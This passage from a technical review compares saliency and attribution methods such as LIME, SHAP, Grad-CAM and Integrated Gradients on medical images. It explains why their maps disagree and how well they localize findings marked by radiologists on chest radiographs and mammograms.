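LIME's superpixels adapt to the image but may not match the anatomy, because the default algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels only by colour and position (*What does LIME really see in images?*, 2021). On a radiograph, it could put a hazy opacity in the same superpixel as the edge of the heart, and LIME would then give both the same value. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise changes the sizes of the superpixels, and with them the areas that LIME marks as relevant. It lets users draw the regions by hand instead. Hand-drawn regions can follow the anatomy better, but if a user outlines the lesion, the map will contain a lesion-shaped region that looks convincing whatever its value.

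### When one sign can replace another

Pneumonia in both lungs is a clinical example of the problem with pixels a and b. If either lung is enough for a high score, covering one lung at a time doesn't lower the score. LIME, SHAP and RISE can detect the effect because they sometimes hide both lungs at once.

These methods also fail when many parts of the image carry the same cue, as with the hospital cue that Zech and colleagues found over most of the film. Suppose 36 of 49 image patches each carried enough of the cue to identify the hospital. Covering one patch would change nothing. RISE hides about half the patches at a time, so at least one of the 36 would almost always stay visible and the map would be flat. Shapley values would give each of the 36 patches 1/36 of the effect, which would appear as a faint tint over most of the film. A flat map can therefore come from a network that relies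 heavily on a widespread shortcut.

A nearly uniform map can also come from a network that hardly uses the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan got nearly uniform RISE maps for three versions of a medical question-answering model and attributed this to the models' weak response to random masking. Using more masks, up to 1,500, made no difference.

If the location of the lesion is known, the user can hide all of it at once. Jaheen replaced each lesion and a 5 mm margin around it with fill from the surrounding tissue, then measured the drop in score. He subtracted the average drop for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast to correct for the effect of the filling itself. This shows whether the network relies on the lesion more than on other tissue, but not which part of the lesion matters.

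### Finite changes and gradients

A gradient is the slope of the score at the original scan, while occlusion measures how much the score changes when part of the scan is covered. The two agree as long as no ReLU unit switches on or off between the original and the covered scan. For example, when a = b = 0.2 and c = 0, the gradient for a is 1, and blackening a (from 0.2 to 0) lowers the score by 0.2.

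With a = b = 1, blackening both signs together switches the unit on halfway to black, and the score then drops. The gradient at the original scan does not reflect this drop, but Integrated Gradients does because it integrates the gradient along the path.

For a chest tube on a radiograph, the gradient shows how the pneumothorax score would change if the tube became slightly brighter. A clinician who suspects that the network relies on the tube as a shortcut wants to know what the score would be without it, which we can estimate by replacing the tube with lung tissue. But if the fill leaves a visible smear, the measured change includes the network's response to the smear.

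## How far the maps disagree, and why

For one image and one three-pixel classifier, the maps described so far highlight the two bright signs, the dark region, all three pixels or nothing, depending on the method. Most of these maps are correct, but they measure different things. Maps of real scans also differ a good deal, partly because of how the software displays the numbers.

### The toy maps side by side

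The toy score is z = 2 − max(0, 1 − a − b) − c. The image has both bright signs (a = b = 1) and a fully dark region (c = 0). Pixels a and b always get equal values, so they share a column.

| Method and setting | a and b, each | c | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | −1 | Effect of a tiny change in one pixel |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.2 | 0.0002 | −1 | The same, averaged over noisy copies |
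| Gradient × pixel value | 0 | 0 | Slope times distance from black |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0 | −1 | No clear quantity |
| Guided Backpropagation, second wiring | 1 | −1 | No clear quantity |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 0.5 | 0 | Share of the rise in score from a black image |
| Integrated Gradients, white reference | 0 | 1 | Share of the rise from a white image |
| Integrated Gradients, healthy reference | 0.5 | 1 | Share of the rise from a healthy image |
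| Blur Integrated Gradients, mirrored border | 0 | 0.67 | Share of the rise from a fully blurred image |
| Occlusion, black fill | 0 | 0 | Drop when one pixel turns black |
| Occlusion, healthy fill | 0 | 1 | Drop when one pixel turns healthy |
| LIME, black fill | 0.5 | 0 | Weight in a weighted sum fitted to masked copies |
| SHAP, black fill | 0.5 | 0 | Average change when the pixel appears on black |
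| SHAP, healthy fill | 0.5 | 1 | Average change when it replaces a healthy pixel |
| RISE, black fill | 2 | 1.75 | Average score with the pixel visible |
| Grad-CAM's arithmetic, last layer | 0 | 0 | Contribution of the last layer's activations |

The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients with a black reference give different results for a, and both are correct, because the gradient measures a slope and Integrated Gradients measures a finite change.

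Occlusion and SHAP both measure finite changes. With black fill, they differ only because SHAP also counts cases where a and b are both hidden.

Switching the reference from black to white moves all the credit from a and b to c. It can also make two methods appear to contradict each other on sign. The plain gradient gives c a value of −1 because brightening c would lower the score, while Integrated Gradients with a white reference gives it +1 because c's darkness raises the score compared with a white image. In Poolpol and colleagues' breast MRI study, the ranking of methods also changed with the fill used to test them.

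The toy classifier has no grid of feature maps, so the last row applies Grad-CAM's multiplication of activation by gradient to its last layer. The ReLU unit outputs 0 and c is 0, so both products are 0 and the entire score of 2 comes from the constant. In the second wiring, z = 1 + a + b − max(0, a + b − 1) − c, the products are 1 for a, 1 for b, −1 for the ReLU unit and 0 for c. Grad-CAM would drop the −1. Each result correctly describes its layer, but the two layers compute the score from different terms.

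Guided Backpropagation is the exception. Its two rows differ for classifiers whose scores match on every image, so both rows cannot be correct answers to the same question about the classifier's behaviour.

### How researchers measure disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues first asked 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies what they would count as disagreement. Of the 25, 21 often saw methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one said the raw values from different methods were not comparable.

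The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Three of them are common in work on images:

- Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) ranks all pixels or regions by importance in each map and correlates the ranks. It is 1 for the same order, around 0 for unrelated maps and −1 for the reverse order.
- Feature agreement is the number of pixels or regions in the top k of both maps, divided by k.
- Sign agreement counts only those shared features that also have the same sign, again divided by k.

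The other three measure whether shared features have the same rank, whether they have the same rank and sign, and what share of all feature pairs appear in the same order.

To interpret an overlap score, readers need to know how much overlap to expect by chance. If two maps are random, about 10% of the pixels in one map's top 10% will also be in the other's. The chance level is lower, about 5% in this case, in studies that use intersection over union (IoU), which divides the shared area by the combined area of the two highlighted regions.

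Work on images also uses SSIM, which compares the maps' means, variances and covariance. Daroya and colleagues write it as

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)],

where μ is a map's mean, σ² its variance and σ₁₂ the covariance between the maps. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the formula stable when the other terms are small, but they can also dominate it. Saliency maps are often dark almost everywhere. Suppose two unrelated maps both have a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.005. With the constants that Daroya and colleagues give, 0.01 and 0.03, their SSIM is 0.75. With the usual constants for maps scaled from 0 to 1, which are 0.0001 and 0.0009, it is 0.08. An SSIM without its constants and a chance level is therefore hard to interpret.

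Whether two maps agree can depend on the choice of measure. The plain gradient gives (0, 0, −1), and Integrated Gradients with a white reference gives (0, 0, 1). Both maps have c as their top pixel, so feature agreement for k = 1 is perfect, but sign agreement is zero. The rank correlation is −1 for the signed values and +1 for the absolute values.

This also happens with trained networks. *A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification* (2026) compares maps for 200 small pictures of clothing. Integrated Gradients was closer to LIME than to SHAP by rank correlation (0.630 and 0.370), but closer to SHAP than to LIME by overlap of the top 10% of pixels (0.343 and 0.275). Rank correlation counts every pixel equally, including the many that neither map highlights, so overlap is probably more relevant to a reader who looks only at the highlighted areas.

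### What practitioners do about it

Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models for tabular data, text and photographs. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed. This fits the toy table, since the first pair measures slopes and the second multiplies slopes by the feature's value or its distance from a reference.

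Across 1,449 photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and Kernel SHAP maps was 0.90, while that between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps was 0.001, about what unrelated maps would get. The first correlation was computed over regions and the second over pixels, so the two are not directly comparable. The agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP is also not very surprising, because both scored the same ready-made object outlines and both fit a weighted sum to masked copies of the image.

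The researchers then asked 25 people from universities and companies to compare five pairs of explanations each, for a model that predicts whether a defendant will be rated likely to reoffend. For each pair of methods, the researchers had chosen the case with the highest rank correlation, but participants still answered 68% of the time that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

Participants who preferred one explanation mostly gave one of three reasons. In 33% of cases they thought the method was inherently better, for example because its paper was newer or its theory stronger. In 32% the explanation matched their intuition, and in 23% they thought LIME and SHAP were the right methods for tabular data. Choosing by intuition is risky for scans because it favours a plausible map over one that reveals the classifier's reliance on a shortcut.

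Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules, such as using their favourite method, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The study's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, comes from 12 of 14 people, none of whom was asked about medical images.

### Measurements on medical images

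The largest recent medical comparison is in a November 2026 preprint by Chapagai and colleagues, who computed Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP maps for the same findings on chest radiographs from three sites. They correlated how strongly the maps concentrated on the chest, rather than correlating the maps pixel by pixel.

For the convolutional network (a DenseNet), Grad-CAM and SHAP correlated at 0.66 to 0.79, depending on the site, while LIME correlated with each of them at only 0.06 to 0.45. For the vision transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well, and Grad-CAM differed from both. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a position paper, makes the related claim that an explanation's stability depends on the combination of network and method.

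These correlations may overstate how similar the maps are. A map on the left lung and a map on the right lung can be equally concentrated on the chest. The measure divides by the share of the image that the chest occupies, so if two methods' maps always fell entirely inside the chest, their values would be identical for every radiograph and correlate perfectly, even if the maps never overlapped. Low correlations are easier to interpret because they show that the methods differ even on this rough summary.

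Other medical studies compare the maps more directly, but on less data or in less detail. *A Deep Learning Framework with Explainability*, whose model predicts whether rectal cancer will return in the lymph nodes, reports SSIM values of 0.772 to 0.930 between Grad-CAM and two relatives, XGradCAM and EigenCAM. Plain gradient maps agreed with them much less. The comparison covers only three patients. EigenCAM extracts the main pattern in the feature maps without considering the class, so it may resemble Grad-CAM only because both maps come from the same layer.

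*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Sigut, Fumero and colleagues, 2023) applied nine methods to 20 networks that detect glaucoma in photographs of the optic nerve. The maps differed, with some agreement between networks of the same design. In *An Explainable AI Exploration of the Machine Learning Classification*, a study of brain hemorrhages on CT, seven methods produced maps that visibly differed in detail and smoothness. Part of that difference comes from the size of the units each method scores. Blurring or sharpening a map can also change its detail and smoothness without rerunning the method.

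### Differences that come only from the display

The plain gradient of the toy image, (0, 0, −1), can produce three different pictures:

- Absolute values give (0, 0, 1), so c is red.
- Keeping only positive values gives (0, 0, 0), an empty map.
- Stretching the range so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 gives (1, 1, 0), so a and b are red.

After the software stretches the map, it looks like the Integrated Gradients map with a black reference, although the gradient for a and b is zero. The software gives a and b the brightest colour because the other values in the map are negative, which makes zero the highest.

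Stretching also hides how small a difference is. The RISE map (2, 2, 1.75) becomes (1, 1, 0), so pixel c gets no colour. Dividing by the highest value gives (1, 1, 0.875), and all three pixels look important.

Capping the highest values makes the rest of a speckled map easier to see but hides differences among those values. Chapagai and colleagues displayed their maps between the 1st and 99.5th percentiles. For a map of 320 × 320 pixels, this gives the 512 pixels with the highest values the same colour, so the reader cannot tell which is highest.

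A saliency map can change depending on whether a program smooths it before or after taking absolute values. Two neighbouring pixels with values of +1 and −1 average to 0, but their absolute values average to 1. A program that smooths first would show nothing there, while one that takes absolute values first would show a warm patch.

A map also depends on which class it explains. Sigut and colleagues explained whichever class the network predicted, so the map for an eye classified as healthy shows evidence for "healthy". A study that always explains the glaucoma score would show a different map of the same eye. *CASE* (2025) tests for class dependence by comparing the highest-scoring pixels in the maps for a network's top two classes. A large overlap suggests that the method highlights the same regions whatever the class.

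Two studies can report different levels of agreement for the same methods because they processed the maps differently before comparing them. The effect of processing depends on the measure of agreement. Stretching a map's values changes its SSIM with another map but not its rank correlation, while taking absolute values can change both.

### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

Even when maps are displayed the same way, an attribution may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. With a linear method, if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, each pixel's attribution depends only on its own function.

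The user wants to know how the score responds when one pixel changes within a certain range, for example whether brightening it raises the score. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The pixel can vary in both directions, and the reference has a value outside the range the user is asking about. A black reference usually meets this condition.
- The possible models include ones with any given behaviour inside that range and a simple piecewise linear shape outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition for piecewise linear behaviour.

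A one-pixel example shows why the attribution can fail. Suppose the pixel's value is 0.5 and the reference is black. The first classifier's score rises steadily from 0 at black to 1 at 0.5 and keeps rising. The second classifier's score rises from 0 at black to 1.2 at 0.4, then falls, passing through 1 at 0.5. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both, because both scores are 1 higher at 0.5 than at black, even though brightening the pixel raises the first score and lowers the second.

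Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two local behaviours and any attribution value, there are two models, one with each behaviour, that both receive that value. A user who sees only the attribution therefore can't reliably tell them apart. The user's sensitivity and specificity can add up to at most 1, the same as guessing. For example, a rule that detected 90% of the models that respond to a pixel could be guaranteed to correctly rule out only 10% of those that don't.

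This is a worst case over all models in the family, and training doesn't pick networks at random from that family, so the researchers also tested trained networks on handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, as did the simpler methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME). On tabular data, the simpler methods sometimes did much better. The experiment is limited as a test for scans, because a clinician asks about a lesion or a marker rather than a single pixel.

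Despite the theorem, the plain gradient reliably shows the effect of a small enough change, and all these methods work for a model that is a weighted sum. A user can also change the input repeatedly and record the score. Suppose the score can change no faster than the pixel value, and the user wants to detect an effect of 1% from changes of up to 5%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random trials on one pixel detect such an effect at least 92% of the time. For ten pixels in a watermark, they calculate that a sensitivity above 90% requires about 20,000 trials, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of pixels.

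A more specific question takes far less computation to answer. A hospital needs only two runs of the classifier, one with each marker, to learn whether swapping a laterality marker changes the score for one radiograph. DeGrave and colleagues did essentially this for their COVID-19 networks.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof depends on the existence of different models that fit the data about equally well. If one model relies on the left lung and another on the right, the ranking has to change between models to be faithful to each.

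### Would agreement show that the maps are right?

In the toy table, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all give (0.5, 0.5, 0) when they use black. They come from both families of methods, but they agree because they all use black. All three give no credit to c, which accounts for half of the difference in score between this image and a healthy one. A hospital that ran all three with black on a radiograph with a pneumothorax could be reassured by matching maps that all missed the dark area.

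Methods can also agree partly because their designs share the same mathematics. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

*Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis* reports that four gradient-based methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, highlighted similar patterns in brain MRI, and says this adds validity to the highlighted regions. But it also attributes the similarity to the methods' shared reliance on the network's weights, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among four independent measurements would be. Guided Backpropagation also tends to copy edges, which is another reason for caution.

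Developers can also train a network so that explanation methods agree more about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers adjust, during training, how much the methods disagree. This may make the network easier to explain, but agreement can't serve as an independent check on the maps if the network was trained to produce it.

Agreement between methods is more informative when they use different fills and calculations, because a single artifact is then less likely to explain it. Even so, all the methods could highlight the lung and miss a cue spread thinly over the whole film.

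Chapagai and colleagues suggest that disagreement between methods might be a useful sign of a wrong prediction, but they didn't test this. A November 2026 preprint by Bitew, Almaw and colleagues, *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, seems to support the idea. They used Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on 2,847 crops from blood smears and counted how many methods supported each prediction. Accuracy rose from 73.8% when no method supported the prediction to 89.5% when all three did.

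However, a method counted as supporting a prediction if its map overlapped the marked parasite, whether or not the map resembled the others. Software therefore can't count the supporting methods for a new patient whose parasites nobody has marked. The count also depends on the parasite's size. Bitew and colleagues highlighted the top quarter of each map and required an IoU of at least 0.5 with the parasite's box, which even a perfectly placed map can reach only if the box fills between one eighth and one half of the crop. If the network also classifies parasites of that size more accurately, the count would rise with accuracy even if the maps carried no information about whether the prediction was right.

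## Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

Maps from different methods can agree and still be wrong, so researchers also measure localization by comparing each map with the abnormality a radiologist has marked on the scan. The scores are easy to misread because even an uninformative map scores above zero, and it scores higher on a large abnormality than on a small one. On chest radiographs, most methods did no better than a fixed guess based on where the disease usually appears.

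### Four measures

Radiologists mark a lesion with either an outline or a box. Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, had three radiologists draw boxes on mammograms from three centers, while Jaheen used outlines. A box includes some healthy tissue. If a round lesion just fits inside a square box, 21% of the box lies outside the lesion. Outlines can also include healthy tissue, since radiologists usually draw one outline around a whole cluster of calcifications and the normal tissue between the specks.

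Four measures are common:

- The hit rate, or pointing game, is the share of scans in which the peak of the map falls inside the marking.
- Intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area, here compares the marking with the part of the map above a chosen cut-off.
- The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) uses every possible cut-off. Precision is the share of the highlighted pixels that lie inside the marking, and recall is the share of the marking that the map highlights. Software lowers the cut-off step by step, plots precision against recall and measures the area under the curve.
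- The share of saliency inside the lesion is the sum of the map's values inside the marking, divided by the sum over the whole image.

The hit rate depends only on each map's most salient pixel, so a map that peaks on the lesion counts as a hit even if 95% of its saliency lies elsewhere. The share of saliency inside the radiologist's marking would be low for that map, but it is also low for a map that spreads a faint tint over the whole scan, even if the lesion stands out clearly to the eye.

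Arun and colleagues chose the AUPRC over the more familiar AUC because lesions are small. Suppose a lesion covers 100 of 10,000 pixels, and at some cut-off the map highlights 80 of them along with 500 healthy pixels. The map looks good on the ROC curve, which the AUC summarizes, because only 5% of the healthy pixels are highlighted. But its precision is only 14%, because the other 86% of the highlighted area is healthy tissue.

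### Chance levels for a small and a large lesion

A nodule might cover 1% of a radiograph and an enlarged heart 25%. A map that gives every pixel a random value is useless for locating either one. Its IoU is calculated using the 10% of pixels with the highest values.

| Measure | Chance level, nodule | Chance level, heart | Best possible, nodule | Best possible, heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
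| IoU, top 10% highlighted | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| AUPRC | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of saliency inside | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

A hit rate of 0.3 would be 30 times the chance level for nodules but barely above it for enlarged hearts. The average hit rate across both kinds of finding depends mostly on how many of each the dataset contains.

The size of the highlighted region also limits the IoU. A region that covers 10% of the image can't score above 0.10 on the nodule, even if it contains the whole nodule. Some studies therefore use Otsu's method, which picks the cut-off for each map that best separates its high values from its low ones. The highlighted area then varies from map to map, and so does the chance level.

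A tolerance around the lesion raises the chance level, most of all for small lesions. Jaheen counts a peak within 5 mm of the outline as a hit. For a round lesion 10 mm across, this quadruples the target area, while for one 50 mm across it adds 44%. He accordingly calculates the chance level from the enlarged target:

chance level of a hit = area of the lesion plus its 5 mm margin / area of the breast.

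For the share of saliency, he uses a measure called the energy lift. It divides the average saliency per pixel inside the lesion by the average in the rest of the breast and takes the logarithm to base 2:

energy lift = log₂ (saliency per pixel in the lesion / saliency per pixel elsewhere in the breast).

A uniform map scores 0 for a lesion of any size, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. If a lesion covering 1% of the breast gets 4% of the saliency, the lift is about 2 bits. If one covering 25% gets 40%, the lift is only about 0.7 bits, although its share of the saliency is ten times as large. Jaheen mixes 1% of a uniform map into each map because the logarithm would otherwise be undefined for a lesion with no saliency. This makes the lowest possible score about −6.6 bits. The highest possible score depends on lesion size (about 6.6 bits for the small lesion here and 2 bits for the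 large one), so a fair comparison between groups of patients has to account for lesion area.

All these chance levels assume that a lesion is equally likely to be anywhere. Real abnormalities are more common in some places than in others, so a map could score well above the area-based level just by highlighting the most common places.

### Eight methods against a fixed guess

Arun and colleagues used a stricter baseline for this reason. They averaged all the markings in the training and validation data into a single picture, bright where the disease most often lies. They then used this average mask as the "map" for every test patient, regardless of what the patient's scan showed.

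As an upper benchmark, they trained networks to locate the disease. For pneumothorax, where the dataset has outlines, they used a U-Net, which classifies every pixel as diseased or not. For pneumonia, where the dataset has boxes, they used a RetinaNet, which draws boxes. The classifiers used for the saliency maps were trained only on the diagnosis. The test sets contained 246 radiographs with pneumothorax and 601 with pneumonia. The main results come from an InceptionV3 classifier, whose maps located the disease better than those of a DenseNet-121.

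| Average AUPRC | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth Integrated Gradients (worst of eight) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (best of eight) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| U-Net or RetinaNet | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI beat the average mask, and it did so on both datasets. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the mask, while the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and both versions of Integrated Gradients were significantly worse. For pneumonia, the mask outscored all seven other methods.

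Most of the difference between the pneumonia and pneumothorax scores comes from the task. The average mask also scored higher on pneumonia. XRAI scored 58% higher than the average mask on pneumothorax and 12% higher on pneumonia. Results also varied widely between patients. XRAI's standard deviation for pneumothorax was 0.240, larger than its average score.

The average mask has an unfair advantage because it contains location information from thousands of markings that the classifier never saw. A map could therefore score lower than the mask overall and still add information about the individual patient. But by this measure, a doctor looking for pneumonia would get more help from seeing the same average mask for every patient than from Grad-CAM.

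Arun and colleagues also scored maps from networks with random weights. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad and Smooth Integrated Gradients located the disease significantly better on the random network than on the trained one, and Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation showed no significant difference. Any localization these four methods achieved on that dataset therefore can't be attributed to what the network had learned. Grad-CAM, XRAI, Guided Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did better with trained weights on both datasets. The study also tested whether the maps change when the weights are randomized, and whether they stay similar when the network is retrained.

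### Radiologists as the comparison

Radiologists disagree about where an abnormality ends, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target for a saliency map. The Harvard Medical School news article *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 study led by Pranav Rajpurkar that compared seven saliency methods with human performance. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest radiographs from Stanford. Three others then independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The team scored both the second group of radiologists and the saliency maps against the first group's outlines.

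The team tested seven methods, but only three of them on all three network architectures. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 did best overall. Averaged over the ten findings, its hit rate was 29% below the radiologists' and its IoU was 24% below. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 66% for the hit rate and 76% for the IoU.

For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), the maps' IoU was more than twice the radiologists'. This probably has more to do with consolidation than with Grad-CAM, because a hazy area has no clear border for two people to agree on. The maps' hit rate, which doesn't depend on agreement about borders, was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

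The maps could localize poorly even when the network classified well. The network recognized tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUC of 0.97, but the peak of the map fell on the device in only about 36% of cases.

Localization was better for large findings and worse for elongated or irregular ones. Some of the size effect is expected because chance levels rise with area. But the gap between the maps and radiologists marking the same findings also widened when the findings were small or irregular. Grad-CAM's coarse grid is a likely reason.

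The maps also overlapped the outlines better when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 over all findings. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring, because the team blanked any map whose predicted probability was below a cut-off, which gave it an IoU of zero. When localization was measured by hit rate, it was related to confidence for only four of the ten findings. Doctors should therefore be careful about trusting a map more because its predicted probability is high.

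Chapagai and colleagues used the same Stanford markings in their 2026 preprint, with networks trained at another hospital. On 520 findings that radiologists had also located, the Grad-CAM peak fell inside the outline for 0.575 of the findings with a DenseNet-121 and 0.381 with a vision transformer. The radiologists' figure was 0.888. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the maps because it includes findings that the network failed to report. Over all 827 outlined findings, the DenseNet's hit rate was 0.541, and it rose to 0.687 for those it had flagged. The transformer's hit rate fell from 0.368 over all findings to 0.151 for those it had flagged, although one would hope that a map showing the evidence for a finding would do better on flagged findings.

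Hit rates varied a good deal between hospitals:

| Hit rate of Grad-CAM, all marked findings | DenseNet-121 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, USA (191 findings, boxes) | 0.487 | 0.188 |
| Stanford, USA (827 findings, outlines) | 0.541 | 0.368 |
| Hanoi, Vietnam (1,243 findings, boxes) | 0.327 | 0.224 |

The hospitals had different mixes of findings, so this table doesn't show that the maps simply got worse in Vietnam. The DenseNet's hit rate ranged from 0.964 for enlarged hearts at the NIH to 0.053 for pleural thickening (a thickened lining of the lung) in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is a big target that is always in about the same place, so always choosing the center of the film would also give a high hit rate. Without a chance level or an average mask for each finding, the 0.964 can't be credited to Grad-CAM. The low figures are easier to interpret. At the NIH, the transformer's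 peak never fell on a marked pneumothorax or infiltration.

### Four breast cancer networks in Finland

Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*, applied Grad-CAM to four published networks for mammograms. The images came from 191 women whose cancer had been found in a Finnish screening program and 191 healthy women of the same age. Two radiologists agreed on outlines for 370 views with cancer. The overlap measure was the Dice coefficient, a close relative of the IoU:

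Dice = 2 × shared area / (highlighted area + lesion area).

The median overlap with the lesion ranged from 0.042 to 0.380, depending on the network. These are best-case figures, because the researchers picked the cut-off for each map that gave the greatest overlap, which a doctor can't do without already knowing where the lesion is.

A map that highlights the entire breast still has a Dice coefficient above zero. For a lesion that covers 1.3% of the breast, the median in Jaheen's data, the coefficient would be 0.026. If the Finnish lesions were of similar size, the network with a median coefficient of 0.042 did little better than highlighting the entire breast.

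This network also detected cancer best, with an AUC of about 0.69. Pertuz and colleagues conclude that successful networks use large areas of the breast, not just the lesion. They may be right, but four networks are too few to establish a trend, and the other three had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.57, hardly better than guessing. Their developers had reported 0.88 to 0.93 on other data. Low overlap is unsurprising for a network that barely detects cancer. The best network's maps were diffuse, which could mean that it uses the whole breast or that Grad-CAM failed to show what it uses.

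### Dense and non-dense breasts

Dense breasts contain more glandular and fibrous tissue, which looks white on a mammogram and can hide a tumor. If saliency maps were also worse in dense breasts, the women whose images are hardest to read would get the least reliable maps. Jaheen's 2026 preprint tests this on 1,345 mammogram views with cancer, including 632 of dense breasts, from 751 patients. He trained three types of convolutional network to distinguish malignant from benign lesions, and explained each view using a network that had not been trained on that patient's images. Since radiologists had found every lesion in the dataset, the study does not cover cancers that dense tissue hid completely.

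Grad-CAM's peak hit 44% of the lesions in dense breasts and 58% in non-dense ones. A random peak would have hit 1.2 percentage points more often in dense breasts, partly because those breasts were smaller, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Integrated Gradients and occlusion showed similar gaps.

However, calcifications made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in non-dense breasts, and all three methods had trouble with calcifications. If a method hit 65% of masses and 35% of calcifications, whatever the density, it would hit about 55% of lesions in non-dense breasts and 47% in dense ones. The mix of lesions alone would cause this 8-point gap, even if dense tissue did not obscure the map.

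Jaheen used regression to estimate the gap between comparable lesions, adjusting for lesion type, lesion and breast area, view angle, ill-defined margins and a few other factors. A negative gap means the maps were worse in dense breasts.

| Method | Hits per 100 cancers, unadjusted | Hits per 100 cancers, adjusted | Energy lift (bits), unadjusted | Energy lift, shared adjustment | Energy lift, separate adjustments |
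|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 | −0.19 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 | −0.24 |

The adjustment removed roughly half of each gap in hits. It removed most of the gap in energy lift for Grad-CAM, all of it for Integrated Gradients and about half for occlusion. Adjusting for lesion type alone accounted for most of the change in lift.

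Occlusion kept a statistically significant gap of −0.56 bits in the main analysis, so the lesion stood out about a third less from its background. But this result depends on assuming that lesion type and the other factors affect all three methods equally. If calcifications worsen occlusion's maps more than Integrated Gradients' maps, a shared adjustment corrects occlusion too little and Integrated Gradients too much. A test clearly favored separate adjustments for each method. With those, all three gaps were about −0.2 bits, and none was significant. Jaheen planned the shared adjustment and ran the separate ones as an exploratory analysis, but the separate adjustments look more credible.

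The occlusion gap also came mainly from EfficientNet, where it was −1.19 bits. It was −0.52 bits for ConvNeXt and −0.07 for ResNet-50, so testing only ResNet-50 would have shown almost no gap.

It is also debatable whether the analysis should adjust for lesion type at all. Dense tissue hides masses more easily than calcifications (bright specks of calcium), which may be one reason why the cancers found in dense breasts are so often calcifications. If so, adjusting for lesion type removes part of the effect of density. When Jaheen adjusted only for factors that density can't have caused, such as breast size and the angle of the view, the gap for Grad-CAM was still −0.51 bits. In any case, adjustment doesn't change the map that a woman with dense breasts gets, and without adjustment the maps for dense breasts were clearly worse on average.

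### Is the gap in the image, the network or the map?

Jaheen's controls are the most useful part of the study because localization scores usually don't show whether some lesions were harder to see to begin with. One control, a contrast map that involves no classifier, subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram (8 mm) from a lightly blurred one (1 mm), leaving small spots that are brighter than their surroundings. This map scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the lesions there are less conspicuous. The unadjusted gaps for all three saliency methods were 0.18 to 0.83 bits larger than the contrast map's, but only occlusion's excess remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

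Grad-CAM maps from networks with random weights showed no density gap. Neither did Integrated Gradients maps, which Jaheen tested only on ResNet-50. The gap therefore depends on something the networks learned.

His test of filling in each lesion showed that the networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, both before and after adjustment. The lower saliency on cancers in dense breasts was therefore partly accurate, because the networks did use those cancers less. The dataset consists of digitized films, and it is not yet known whether the same holds for modern digital mammograms.

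The main objection to judging saliency methods by localization is that a low score may be caused by the network rather than the method, as it partly was here, and a high score may be due to chance. Arun and colleagues point out that networks may also use signs that no outline of the disease would include, such as low lung volumes or the look of a film from a portable machine, both of which suggest that the patient is already in hospital.

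The objection is right about faithfulness, and better overlap measures will not answer it. Filling in the lesion, as Jaheen did, at least shows whether the network depends on it, and comparison with an average mask shows how much of a high score could come from typical lesion locations.

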